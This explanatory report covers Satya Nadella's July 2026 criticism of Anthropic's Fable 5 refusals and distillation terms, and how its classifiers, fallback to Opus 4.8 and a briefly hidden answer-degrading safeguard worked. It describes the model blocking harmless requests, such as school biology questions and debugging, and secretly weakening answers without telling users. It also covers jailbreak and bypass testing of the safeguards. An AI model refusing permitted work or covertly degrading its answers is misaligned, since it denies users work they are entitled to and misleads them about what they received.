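# Satya Nadella's July 2026 criticism of Anthropic's Fable 5 restrictions and distillation policy

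## What Nadella said, and where he said it

In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, twice criticised the companies that build the most capable AI models. On Sunday 12 July he published an essay on X, *The Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), calling it "ironic" that these companies train their models on public data and then restrict customers who want to train their own models on the output. He named none of the companies. On Wednesday 15 July he told a group of Microsoft engineers that the way Anthropic's Fable model refuses requests "doesn't make sense". These remarks were internal and became public through CNBC, which obtained a copy.

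The two statements concern different restrictions, and Anthropic could drop either one and keep the other. In the essay, Nadella objected to contract terms that govern what customers may do with a model's answers, and in the meeting he objected to a product's refusal of some requests.

### The companies and the products

Anthropic is an American AI developer that makes the Claude models. Microsoft has invested in it, sells its models, builds products on them and competes with it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos model, with guardrails that bar its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to The Manila Times' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the most powerful model Anthropic had yet offered for wide use. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic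 offers it only to organisations it has vetted.

Microsoft sells Fable 5 through Foundry, a service that offers developers more than 11,000 models. Microsoft told customers in its launch announcement that Anthropic had placed limits on the model in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

Such limits are enforced largely by a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a restricted area. When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, often answers instead. Nadella used the word "refuses", and he may have meant this switch as well as cases where the model or its safeguards decline to do what the user asked.

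Copilot is Microsoft's family of AI assistants. It includes GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Copilot Cowork, a workplace tool that runs on Anthropic's models. It also includes an assistant for the Microsoft 365 office programs. Fortune (2026) noted in August that this assistant had more than 30 million paid seats, a figure Nadella gave in the company's summer earnings report. Until the spring, separate parts of Microsoft ran the consumer and business versions of Copilot. Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026), dated 17 March, reports their merger under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. The engineers at the July meeting work on Copilot, so Nadella was complaining about Fable to people whose products depend partly on Anthropic.

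### The essay of 12 July

Nadella wrote for businesses and put the question "how should firms protect their core IP?" under the title. He posted the piece on X and on his personal blog. The marketing-trade site PPC Land reported 6.2 million views a day after publication, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* later put the figure at 10 million.

The essay is mostly about Nadella's worry that a company using an AI model gives away its know-how through what he calls "exhaust": the prompts its staff write, the tools its AI agents use and the corrections people make when the model gets something wrong. He brings up distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, when he complains about the terms on which the AI companies do business.

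In the sentence that drew the headlines, Nadella first granted that the world needs the innovation that results when model providers can rely on "fair use rights" for their training on public data. Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's permission, and AI companies rely on it to defend training on books, articles and web pages they have not licensed. Nadella thus sided with the labs on copyright, or at least did not dispute their position. He found it ironic that the same providers then "impose restrictive terms on distillation" and also "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data".

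That sentence contains two complaints. The first is that a lab is inconsistent if it learned from other people's work without asking and now forbids its customers to learn from its own. The second is that the learning goes only one way, because paying customers' prompts and corrections may improve the lab's models, but those customers may not learn from the models in return. If a lab had trained only on licensed text, the first complaint would not apply to it, but the second still could.

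"Ironic" is a fairly mild word. It is not an accusation of illegality or, on its own, a request to change the terms. Elsewhere in the essay, Nadella went further. He predicted that enterprises "will demand the rights to use model outputs" to train or adjust their own models, and he advised companies to keep the ability to use outputs "from your own tasks and queries". The second phrase describes something narrower than a general freedom to copy a rival's model. It would easily cover a bank that trains a small model on the answers to its own compliance questions, but it would be harder to apply to a competitor that sends millions of questions to a model purely to reproduce its abilities.

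Nadella does not mention refusals or safeguards in the long extracts that PPC Land published. The closest he comes is asking companies whether they could carry on if "any one model you are using is taken away", which is about losing a supplier.

### The remarks of 15 July

Three days later, Nadella criticized Fable in spoken remarks. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (Tolomia, 2026), written for Quartz, and the news-summary site NeuronFeed give the fullest English accounts of CNBC's report, with the same quotations. Nadella described using Fable "when it refuses for any random thing", asked the engineers when they had last had "a creation tool that was so editorially controlled", and then said, "It doesn't make sense."

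There are two objections here as well, and they need different evidence. "Any random thing" is a claim about accuracy, that Fable refuses harmless requests, and one can check it by counting those refusals. "Editorially controlled" is an objection of principle. It likens Anthropic to an editor who decides what may appear, and implies that a tool for making things should leave that decision to the person using it. Classifiers that never flagged a harmless request would resolve the complaint about randomness but not the one about control.

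Nadella's published remarks include no example of a refused request. This makes the claim about accuracy hard to assess from the remarks alone, since "random" could describe a recipe, a piece of security code or a question about training large models. The last is plausible, because an Anthropic support page indicates that questions about some elements of large-scale model development may go to an older model, and people who build AI products might well ask such questions. But the reporting supplied this detail as background, and Nadella's quoted remarks don't connect his annoyance to it.

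In the meeting, he also praised the merger of the Copilot teams as something "we should have done maybe day one". He returned to the essay's point that too few companies have their own AI capability, which he calls "token capital". He told the engineers that there cannot be "only two companies in the world with token capital" while "everybody else is renting it".

Tolomia reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the remarks and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic had already conceded part of Nadella's factual point two weeks before his remarks. When it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July after a suspension, it warned that the new safeguards would "flag a slightly higher fraction of harmless requests" than the old ones.

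### Who connected the essay with Anthropic

Nadella's quoted remarks to the engineers do not mention distillation or Anthropic's policy on it. Eastmoney's *微软CEO据悉在内部批评Anthropic* (2026), a third account of CNBC's report, reprinted from a Chinese financial news service, does not mention them either. It cites the previous Sunday's essay, but for a different passage, in which Nadella quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, on customers wanting to own their means of production. CNBC had a copy of the remarks, and the quotations run to only a few sentences, so Nadella may have said more. On the published record, he criticised Anthropic by name only for Fable's refusals.

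The press attached Anthropic's name to the essay. The clearest example is EconDash's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella takes a veiled swipe at Anthropic*, a repost of a news article that acknowledges Nadella named no lab but calls his comments "especially targeted toward Anthropic". The article also says he called the labs' complaints about distillation hypocritical, but that is the outlet's word and is harsher than "ironic".

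The inference is circumstantial but plausible. Anthropic had been unusually vocal about distillation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained earlier in the year that Chinese developers were using Claude to train their own models. In June the company wrote to two US senators, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, accusing the Chinese technology group Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack" against it. A reader who saw a sentence about labs and distillation a few weeks later would naturally think of Anthropic.

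Other outlets read the essay as criticizing OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* pointed out that both companies forbid distillation in their terms of service. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, took the essay as a warning to companies that use models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This reading fits the text better. Nadella wrote about "model providers" in the plural and about a "status quo", which suggests he was not singling out one firm. The reading also fits his remark to the engineers about two companies holding the token capital, although he did not name the two in the words that CNBC published. The essay's criticism therefore covers both Anthropic and OpenAI, in which Microsoft has also invested billions.

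### From the launch to the meeting

Nadella made both statements within about five weeks of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model for much of that time.

- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5, and Microsoft offers it to customers through Foundry.
- 10 June: The technology site The Verge reports that Microsoft is limiting its own employees' use of the model because of Anthropic's rules on keeping data. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy, as Babu (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, reported for Reuters.
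- 12 June: Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 to comply with a US export-control directive. The cutoff is worldwide and covers Mythos 5 too.
- Mid-June: Nadella urges organisations to make sure they can switch from one general-purpose model to another, in comments that the trade publication The Stack reported days after the cutoff.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 with new safeguards.
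- 12 July: Nadella publishes the essay.
- 15 July: Nadella speaks to the Copilot engineers.

By the day of the meeting, Fable 5 had been available to customers for a total of about two and a half weeks, mostly with the July safeguards, which Anthropic expected to catch harmless requests more often. Nadella did not say which period his complaint came from, but if he was going by recent use, he was judging the model in its stricter form. In June, before either July statement, he was already pressing the case for switching between suppliers. The immediate problem then was a government order rather than Fable's refusals.

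### The claims

Four claims come out of all this, two from each statement.

At the meeting, Nadella claimed that Fable refuses harmless requests often enough or erratically enough to look random, which is a factual claim about error rates. He also argued that nobody should exercise editorial control over a creation tool. Error rates can't settle that question, because it depends on what a toolmaker owes to users and to the people they might harm.

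The essay claims that a lab is inconsistent if it relies on fair use to train on other people's work and then restricts distillation of its own. Whether that holds depends on how similar the two kinds of learning are, both in law and in their effects on the party whose work is used. The essay also claims that labs are free to learn from their customers while customers may not learn from the labs. That depends on what the contracts allow each side to do, which may differ between a large business and a person with a monthly subscription.

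## How Fable 5's restrictions work

Nadella's complaint that Fable "refuses" could refer to several different experiences. In an outright refusal, the user gets only a message that the system has declined the request. In a visible fallback, which is what usually happens in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model Opus 4.8 answers instead, with a notice about the switch. For a few days in June, Anthropic also deliberately weakened some of Fable's answers without telling the users who received them. This hidden degradation affected very few requests but caused most of the anger.

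News coverage often mixed up the three restrictions. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, began by saying that Fable 5 "doesn't respond" to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and explained only further down that Opus 4.8 can take over such prompts. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the hidden weakening as a quiet handover to a lesser model, although Fable 5 wrote those answers itself. WinBuzzer (2026) mistook the hidden weakening for a measure against distillation. Anthropic aimed the weakening at people who build large AI models, and dealt with distillation separately and openly.

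Opus 4.8 belongs to Anthropic's Opus line, so any report that blocked requests went to an "earlier version of Fable" is wrong. Opus 4.8 was the company's flagship until Fable 5 appeared, and it costs half as much to use as Fable 5.

### From the prompt to the answer

Anthropic blocks requests for Fable 5 to search code for security holes, because such a search would also help someone planning an attack.

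Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, describes a two-stage screening process for cybersecurity. A probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers Fable computes internally as it processes text. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable answers as usual. Otherwise, the conversation goes to a classifier, which needs more computation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

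This design contradicts a detail in another article from The Batch, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which says that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. At least for cybersecurity, Fable 5 must have started processing the prompt for the probe to have activations to read.

A block can also come late in a task, because the classifiers check Fable's output as well as the user's request, and a long task may look harmless for some time. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to attack the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In a separate coding test, once a run was blocked, Opus 4.8 handled the rest of it, even if the later steps were not suspicious.

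If the request came from Claude's website or the desktop or mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the programmer sees a notice naming the model that answered.

When Fable 5 refuses a request sent through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, the developer's software receives a response marked "refusal" and a label for the area that triggered it. No other model takes over by default. The labels listed in *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers, include "cyber", "bio" and "frontier_llm", each with a short explanation that the software can show to a user. The developer can write code that sends the request to a different model, or switch on a fallback run by Anthropic, which retries the request with Opus 4.8 and marks the answer to show this. According to Anthropic's billing guide, developers who resend requests themselves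 can receive a credit that reduces what they pay for the second model to read the same prompt.

Users cannot turn off fallback in some other Claude interfaces, including Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Users can therefore miss a fallback that is visible by Anthropic's definition.

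So the same block can look like a slightly worse answer in one place and a refusal in another. Nadella didn't say how he was using Fable. If he was using a tool that Microsoft had built on the API, "refuses" may have been accurate, and Microsoft's developers might have been able to soften the refusal by switching on the fallback. This is a guess, because Anthropic's documentation covers its own API and Microsoft's Foundry service may handle blocks differently.

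The model can also refuse a request without a classifier, because Anthropic trains it to turn down some dangerous requests. A developer sees the word "refusal" in both cases and has to check the label to tell them apart. The trained refusals also cover subjects well outside the restricted areas, such as child safety, and Anthropic found that the model very rarely turned down harmless requests on those subjects. If Nadella's "random thing" was a refusal of an ordinary request, the classifiers are more likely the cause.

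A request that falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 can still go unanswered, because Opus 4.8 has safeguards too. These include older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic runs on all its recent top models.

### Cybersecurity

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which Opus 4.8 responds instead of Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell the user each time this happened.

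The cybersecurity classifiers cover requests to write an attack as well as the surrounding work, such as scouting a target and moving between computers inside a network. Anthropic deliberately included dual-use tasks, which are equally useful to defenders and attackers. The classifiers also block some tasks that few programmers would consider hacking, such as rebuilding a program from its compiled form. Anthropic therefore published no Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, which tests models on that task.

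Anthropic says it restricts Fable 5 because the underlying model excels at finding and exploiting software flaws, and so would make attacks easier and cheaper. Its tests support the claim about ability. In one, Anthropic gave its models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with the browser's outer protections removed, and asked for a working attack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Passing a hacking request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of what an attacker would want from Fable, but it also removes it for security professionals doing legitimate work.

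Anthropic points these professionals to Opus 4.8, which they can access through its Cyber Verification Program. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that the stronger Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic drew the biology and chemistry restriction even more broadly. Its earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that this was too broad. It explained that it had preferred to release the model soon with crude limits and narrow them later.

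Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was downgraded from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 the day after the launch. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Nobody could learn to make a weapon from a definition of protein, so the block was a false positive by ordinary standards. But Anthropic had set up the system to send most biology questions to another model, so it was working roughly as intended.

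Anthropic said it went beyond restricting weapons work because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. Its example involved a virus that doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. Anthropic's models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, despite having no training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

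The System Card gives stronger evidence. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair planned how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had a generalist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing expertise. The exercise was very small, and it involved planning a defence, not a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

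Anthropic was thus restricting a whole field of science because of a danger it thought possible but had not established. Whether this is prudent or excessive, it affects students asking about cell biology even though the risk comes from other people.

### Distillation

The distillation classifier relies more on the pattern of use than on the subject of the questions. Anthropic said it had previously identified large-scale efforts to extract Claude's abilities and train competing models in authoritarian countries. If its classifiers flag a request as part of such an effort, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. The developer documentation gives one example of a request the classifiers block, an attempt to extract the summary of the model's reasoning.

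The stated reason is again safety, since a developer who copied Fable 5 could release a nearly as capable model without its safeguards. Anyone the classifier flags still gets answers from Opus 4.8 and loses only Fable 5's extra ability.

This classifier is also separate from the contract terms Nadella criticised in his essay. The terms apply to every customer, including those whose requests the classifier would never flag, so a company can break them without being blocked. A blocked request doesn't prove that a company has broken the terms.

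### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted a fourth area, the development of frontier language models (the most advanced models at a given time). It disclosed this restriction on page 13 of the system card but did not mention it in the launch post.

The restriction covered requests for help with the technical work of building such models, which most programmers who work with AI don't do. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, which prepare and feed in the large amounts of text that a model first learns from; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the work over many computers; and the design of specialised AI chips.

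The current System Card gives Anthropic's reasoning. The company feared that Fable 5 would help other developers more quickly build powerful systems with the same risks as its own but weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that danger was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that technical enforcement would stop the people most willing to ignore the terms. The restriction also protects Anthropic from competition, even if the safety argument is sincere.

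Unlike Fable 5's other safeguards, this one was hidden from users. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, preserved Anthropic's original wording of 9 June, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for this area "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Instead, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well.

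Anthropic named three methods for making the answers worse. It could change the user's prompt before the model received it. It could apply steering vectors, which adjust the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a model by changing only a small number of its values. With any of these, the user would see a normal-looking answer from Fable 5 and have no reason to seek help elsewhere.

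Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what Anthropic called apparent distress. Anthropic, which studies whether its models might have something like welfare, reported that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The traffic figure is an average across all Fable 5 users, nearly all of whom never ask about training a large model. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable as much as everyone else did, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. The share would have been lower for heavier users, but the effect on a laboratory that builds models could have been large.

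The 0.03% figure was a forecast for the hidden version alone, and Anthropic removed it from the system card when rewriting the passage. It isn't comparable with the company's better-known figure of less than 5%, which is the share of sessions in which a visible safeguard triggers.

### The objections and the apology

The reaction began within hours of the launch, and much of it concerned the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user, and warned that it could silently damage many kinds of work, including some of his own. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, reproduced the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He argued elsewhere that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned, the field's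 term for AI that does not act as its users or makers intend. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried about measurement, since an academic who tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks might publish a low score and never learn that Anthropic had caused it.

Other objections would have applied even to a visible restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He said that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities would slow down science. He imagined an Alzheimer's researcher whose assistant becomes "a bit dumb" when a question turns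 to AI. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, quoted by WinBuzzer, said that Anthropic seemed to be starting to pull up the ladder behind it.

Howard's point is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. If the worry is the overall pace of AI development, a rule that slows everyone except the leading company addresses only part of it. Anthropic could reply that it has better safeguards than its rivals, but outsiders would have to take that largely on trust, just after Anthropic had given them a reason to distrust it.

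Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The next day the company posted details for developers and amended the system card. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did, and the API would return a reason.

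In the developers' post, which Willison also preserved, Anthropic explained why it had chosen a hidden safeguard. If people can see when a safeguard triggers, they can keep rewording a request until it doesn't, so a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust. Attackers can't tell when a hidden one triggers, so Anthropic could target it narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The spokesperson therefore warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the visible classifiers.

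The explanation is plausible, and it means that the open system would block some people with harmless questions about training models whom the hidden system would not have blocked. But they would know they had been blocked and could go to another model. For a working engineer that seems clearly better, since a wrong answer that looks right can waste days of work.

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but said Anthropic would have done much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, published in The Batch, also criticized Anthropic, asking readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build applications that competed with its own.

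### The suspension

On Friday 12 June, two days after the apology, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The directive required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. This account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

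Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. After testing, it maintained that the reported technique had exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, first in Anthropic's own products and on its developer platform. Anthropic promised to restore it on Microsoft's Foundry and the other cloud services as quickly as possible.

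Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The extra false positives it had warned of would occur during routine coding and debugging, which is everyday work for the people Nadella addressed two weeks later.

In the same post, Anthropic explained that many of these false positives are deliberate. Its classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as an order to build a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security holes. They also block requests that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin makes it less likely that something dangerous gets through, and a person who finds a small gap in the safeguards will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users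 but accepted that in order to offer the rest of the model widely.

A block inside the safety margin looks like a malfunction to the user. Nadella's "any random thing" fairly describes how it might feel to have an ordinary debugging session interrupted for no apparent reason. But if Anthropic's account is right, the system is designed to treat uncertain cases as dangerous, and better engineering would reduce the number of uncertain cases without changing the decision to block them.

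Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own summary of a favourable verdict on its product. Read literally, the praise also covers the original safeguards, which is slightly odd because a bypass of those had just led the government to restrict the model.

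Earlier tests by another government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, had more mixed results. Before the launch, the institute found a way past the cyber safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time it needed did not measure the safeguards' relative strength. Anthropic separately paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour at once.

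All these tests measure whether harmful requests get through. A system that blocked every request would pass them, so the reviewers' verdict, even if accurate, does not rebut a complaint that harmless requests are being blocked.

Anthropic then announced that it was drafting a common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If governments and companies agreed on such a scale, a minor bypass might no longer lead to a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic would have less reason to keep its margin so wide. Microsoft was therefore helping to address one cause of the strictness Nadella criticized.

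### The safeguards on 15 July

When Nadella spoke to the Copilot engineers, Fable 5 had classifiers in all four areas, and Anthropic's stated policy was to tell users whenever one triggered. The hidden safeguard had been gone since June. He can't have been complaining about it anyway, because the people it affected would have received an answer and noticed no refusal.

The cybersecurity classifiers were stricter than at launch. The biology and chemistry restriction was still broad, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic loosened it substantially only in August. Engineers who build AI assistants would rarely trigger the biology and chemistry restriction. They would be more likely to trigger the new cybersecurity classifier while debugging, or the frontier-development classifier if they also trained large models. Anthropic described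 the frontier-development classifier as narrow and expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI development.

When the system blocked a request, the user could reword it or accept the answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also announced programmes at launch to give two groups a way around the classifiers. Vetted security organisations could get Mythos 5, and a small number of biology researchers were to get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. None of these programmes covered people who build large models.

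## How often Fable 5 blocks harmless requests

"Refuses for any random thing" could mean that Fable refuses often or that its refusals are unpredictable. EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in* took Nadella to mean a high rate of refusals, but the remarks CNBC published don't include a rate. A filter could block every chemistry request and nothing else, which would frustrate chemists but be predictable. It could also interrupt one debugging session in a hundred for no reason the programmer could see, which would feel random despite being rare.

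The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Some arithmetic shows that this figure reveals little about how often they block harmless requests.

### The arithmetic of false positives

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Even with a low false positive rate and a high detection rate, nearly all the requests a classifier flags can be harmless, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

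Here is an example with invented numbers. People start 1,000,000 sessions, of which 0.1% are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 19,980 | 20,970 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 979,020 | 979,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 20,970 flagged sessions are harmful, a precision of 4.7%. The company could truthfully say that its safeguards leave about 98% of sessions unaffected, even though almost everyone who gets blocked has done nothing wrong.

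Precision depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1% of sessions were harmful instead of 0.1%, about a third of the sessions the same classifier flagged would be harmful. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give the share of harmful sessions, so nobody can work out Fable 5's precision from it.

The percentage flagged also depends on whether it is measured by session or by request, because a session counts once however many requests it contains. If, again with invented numbers, each session has 50 requests and 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards once, then the safeguards flag 0.1% of requests. Neither percentage would be the false positive rate, because both include requests that the classifier was right to flag.

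### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch post of 9 June, reports that on average more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, based on early data. The remaining sessions include both correct and mistaken triggers, so fewer than one session in twenty could have contained a false positive at launch.

That is still enough for a regular user to notice. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A programmer can easily have 20 sessions in a couple of weeks.

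But the sessions aren't independent, because blocks cluster by subject. A biology student may be blocked nearly every time and a novelist never. If everyone used the model equally, 4% of users did only biology, and the safeguards stopped all of their sessions and nobody else's, the average would be 4%, but each user's own rate would be either 0% or 100%. The 64% figure is therefore too high for most people and far too low for some.

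### Tests by outsiders

The most direct outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, has no named author. It reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester put each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code as a separate job.

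| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

The block rates by subject are more useful than the overall rate of 36%, which means little because it depends on the subjects the tester chose. Fable 5 would not answer a question about natural selection in giraffes, or one about which senses work by detecting chemicals. It blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions, so its blocking did not match the danger of the questions very closely.

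The samples are small. Zero blocks in 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 6%, so the test doesn't rule out occasional blocks in those subjects. Exam questions about computer security are also unlike a programmer's requests to fix code. The tester warned that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

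Claude Code normally hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but in this test it refused them, with an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The tester pointed out that one such error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents are working together.

Professional testers met the same problem on a larger scale. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected their results from June:

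- Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests of economically useful work into one index, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, reported refusals on about 35%.
- Vals AI, which runs both public and private tests, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

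Vals AI scored Fable 5 once using Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused, and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the set.

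These rates are far above 5% because benchmarks contain much more hard science than ordinary use does, so they do not contradict Anthropic's average. They show that a person's subject is a much better predictor than the average of how often Fable 5 will block their requests.

A task can still succeed after a false positive. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

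### Coding after the July relaunch

None of those tests covers the weeks after the 1 July relaunch, the period Nadella was most likely talking about. Anthropic expected more false positives in coding and debugging but didn't say how many. It described the rise as slight across harmless requests in general, but the rise could be larger for programmers if nearly all the extra false positives affect them.

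Users complained within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that they found coding more restricted and basic biology questions still blocked. Anthropic replied on X that it would try to get better at separating misuse from legitimate work in the coming weeks.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the pseudonymous software blogger paddo (2026), reports that the outside tester BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Many users had concluded that Anthropic had made the model itself less capable. The rerun is the best outside evidence on coding from July. In paddo's account, it shows why performance declined but not how often this affected ordinary programmers.

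The other evidence is anecdotal. A blogger at the AI company WaveSpeed had two requests flagged as cybersecurity, one about the structure of a log format and the other about a software flaw fixed years earlier. Interconnects noted at launch that examples of over-sensitive filters were already spreading online. The Executive Brief's headline *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* greatly overstates Anthropic's admission, which was only that its safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% refers to all triggers, not just greetings.

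Screenshots of a chatbot blocking a greeting show that this kind of error happens, but not how often, because people don't post the conversations that go normally. A hundred such screenshots could come from a system that makes this mistake once in ten thousand conversations or once in ten. User reports can also undercount errors, because users who miss the fallback notice don't know they have anything to report. Nadella's remark is one such report, with a much larger audience than most.

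### Over-refusal and missed harms

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it could properly have answered. Evaluators need to measure both over-refusal and how often a model refuses harmful requests, since a model could score perfectly on the first by answering everything or on the second by refusing everything.

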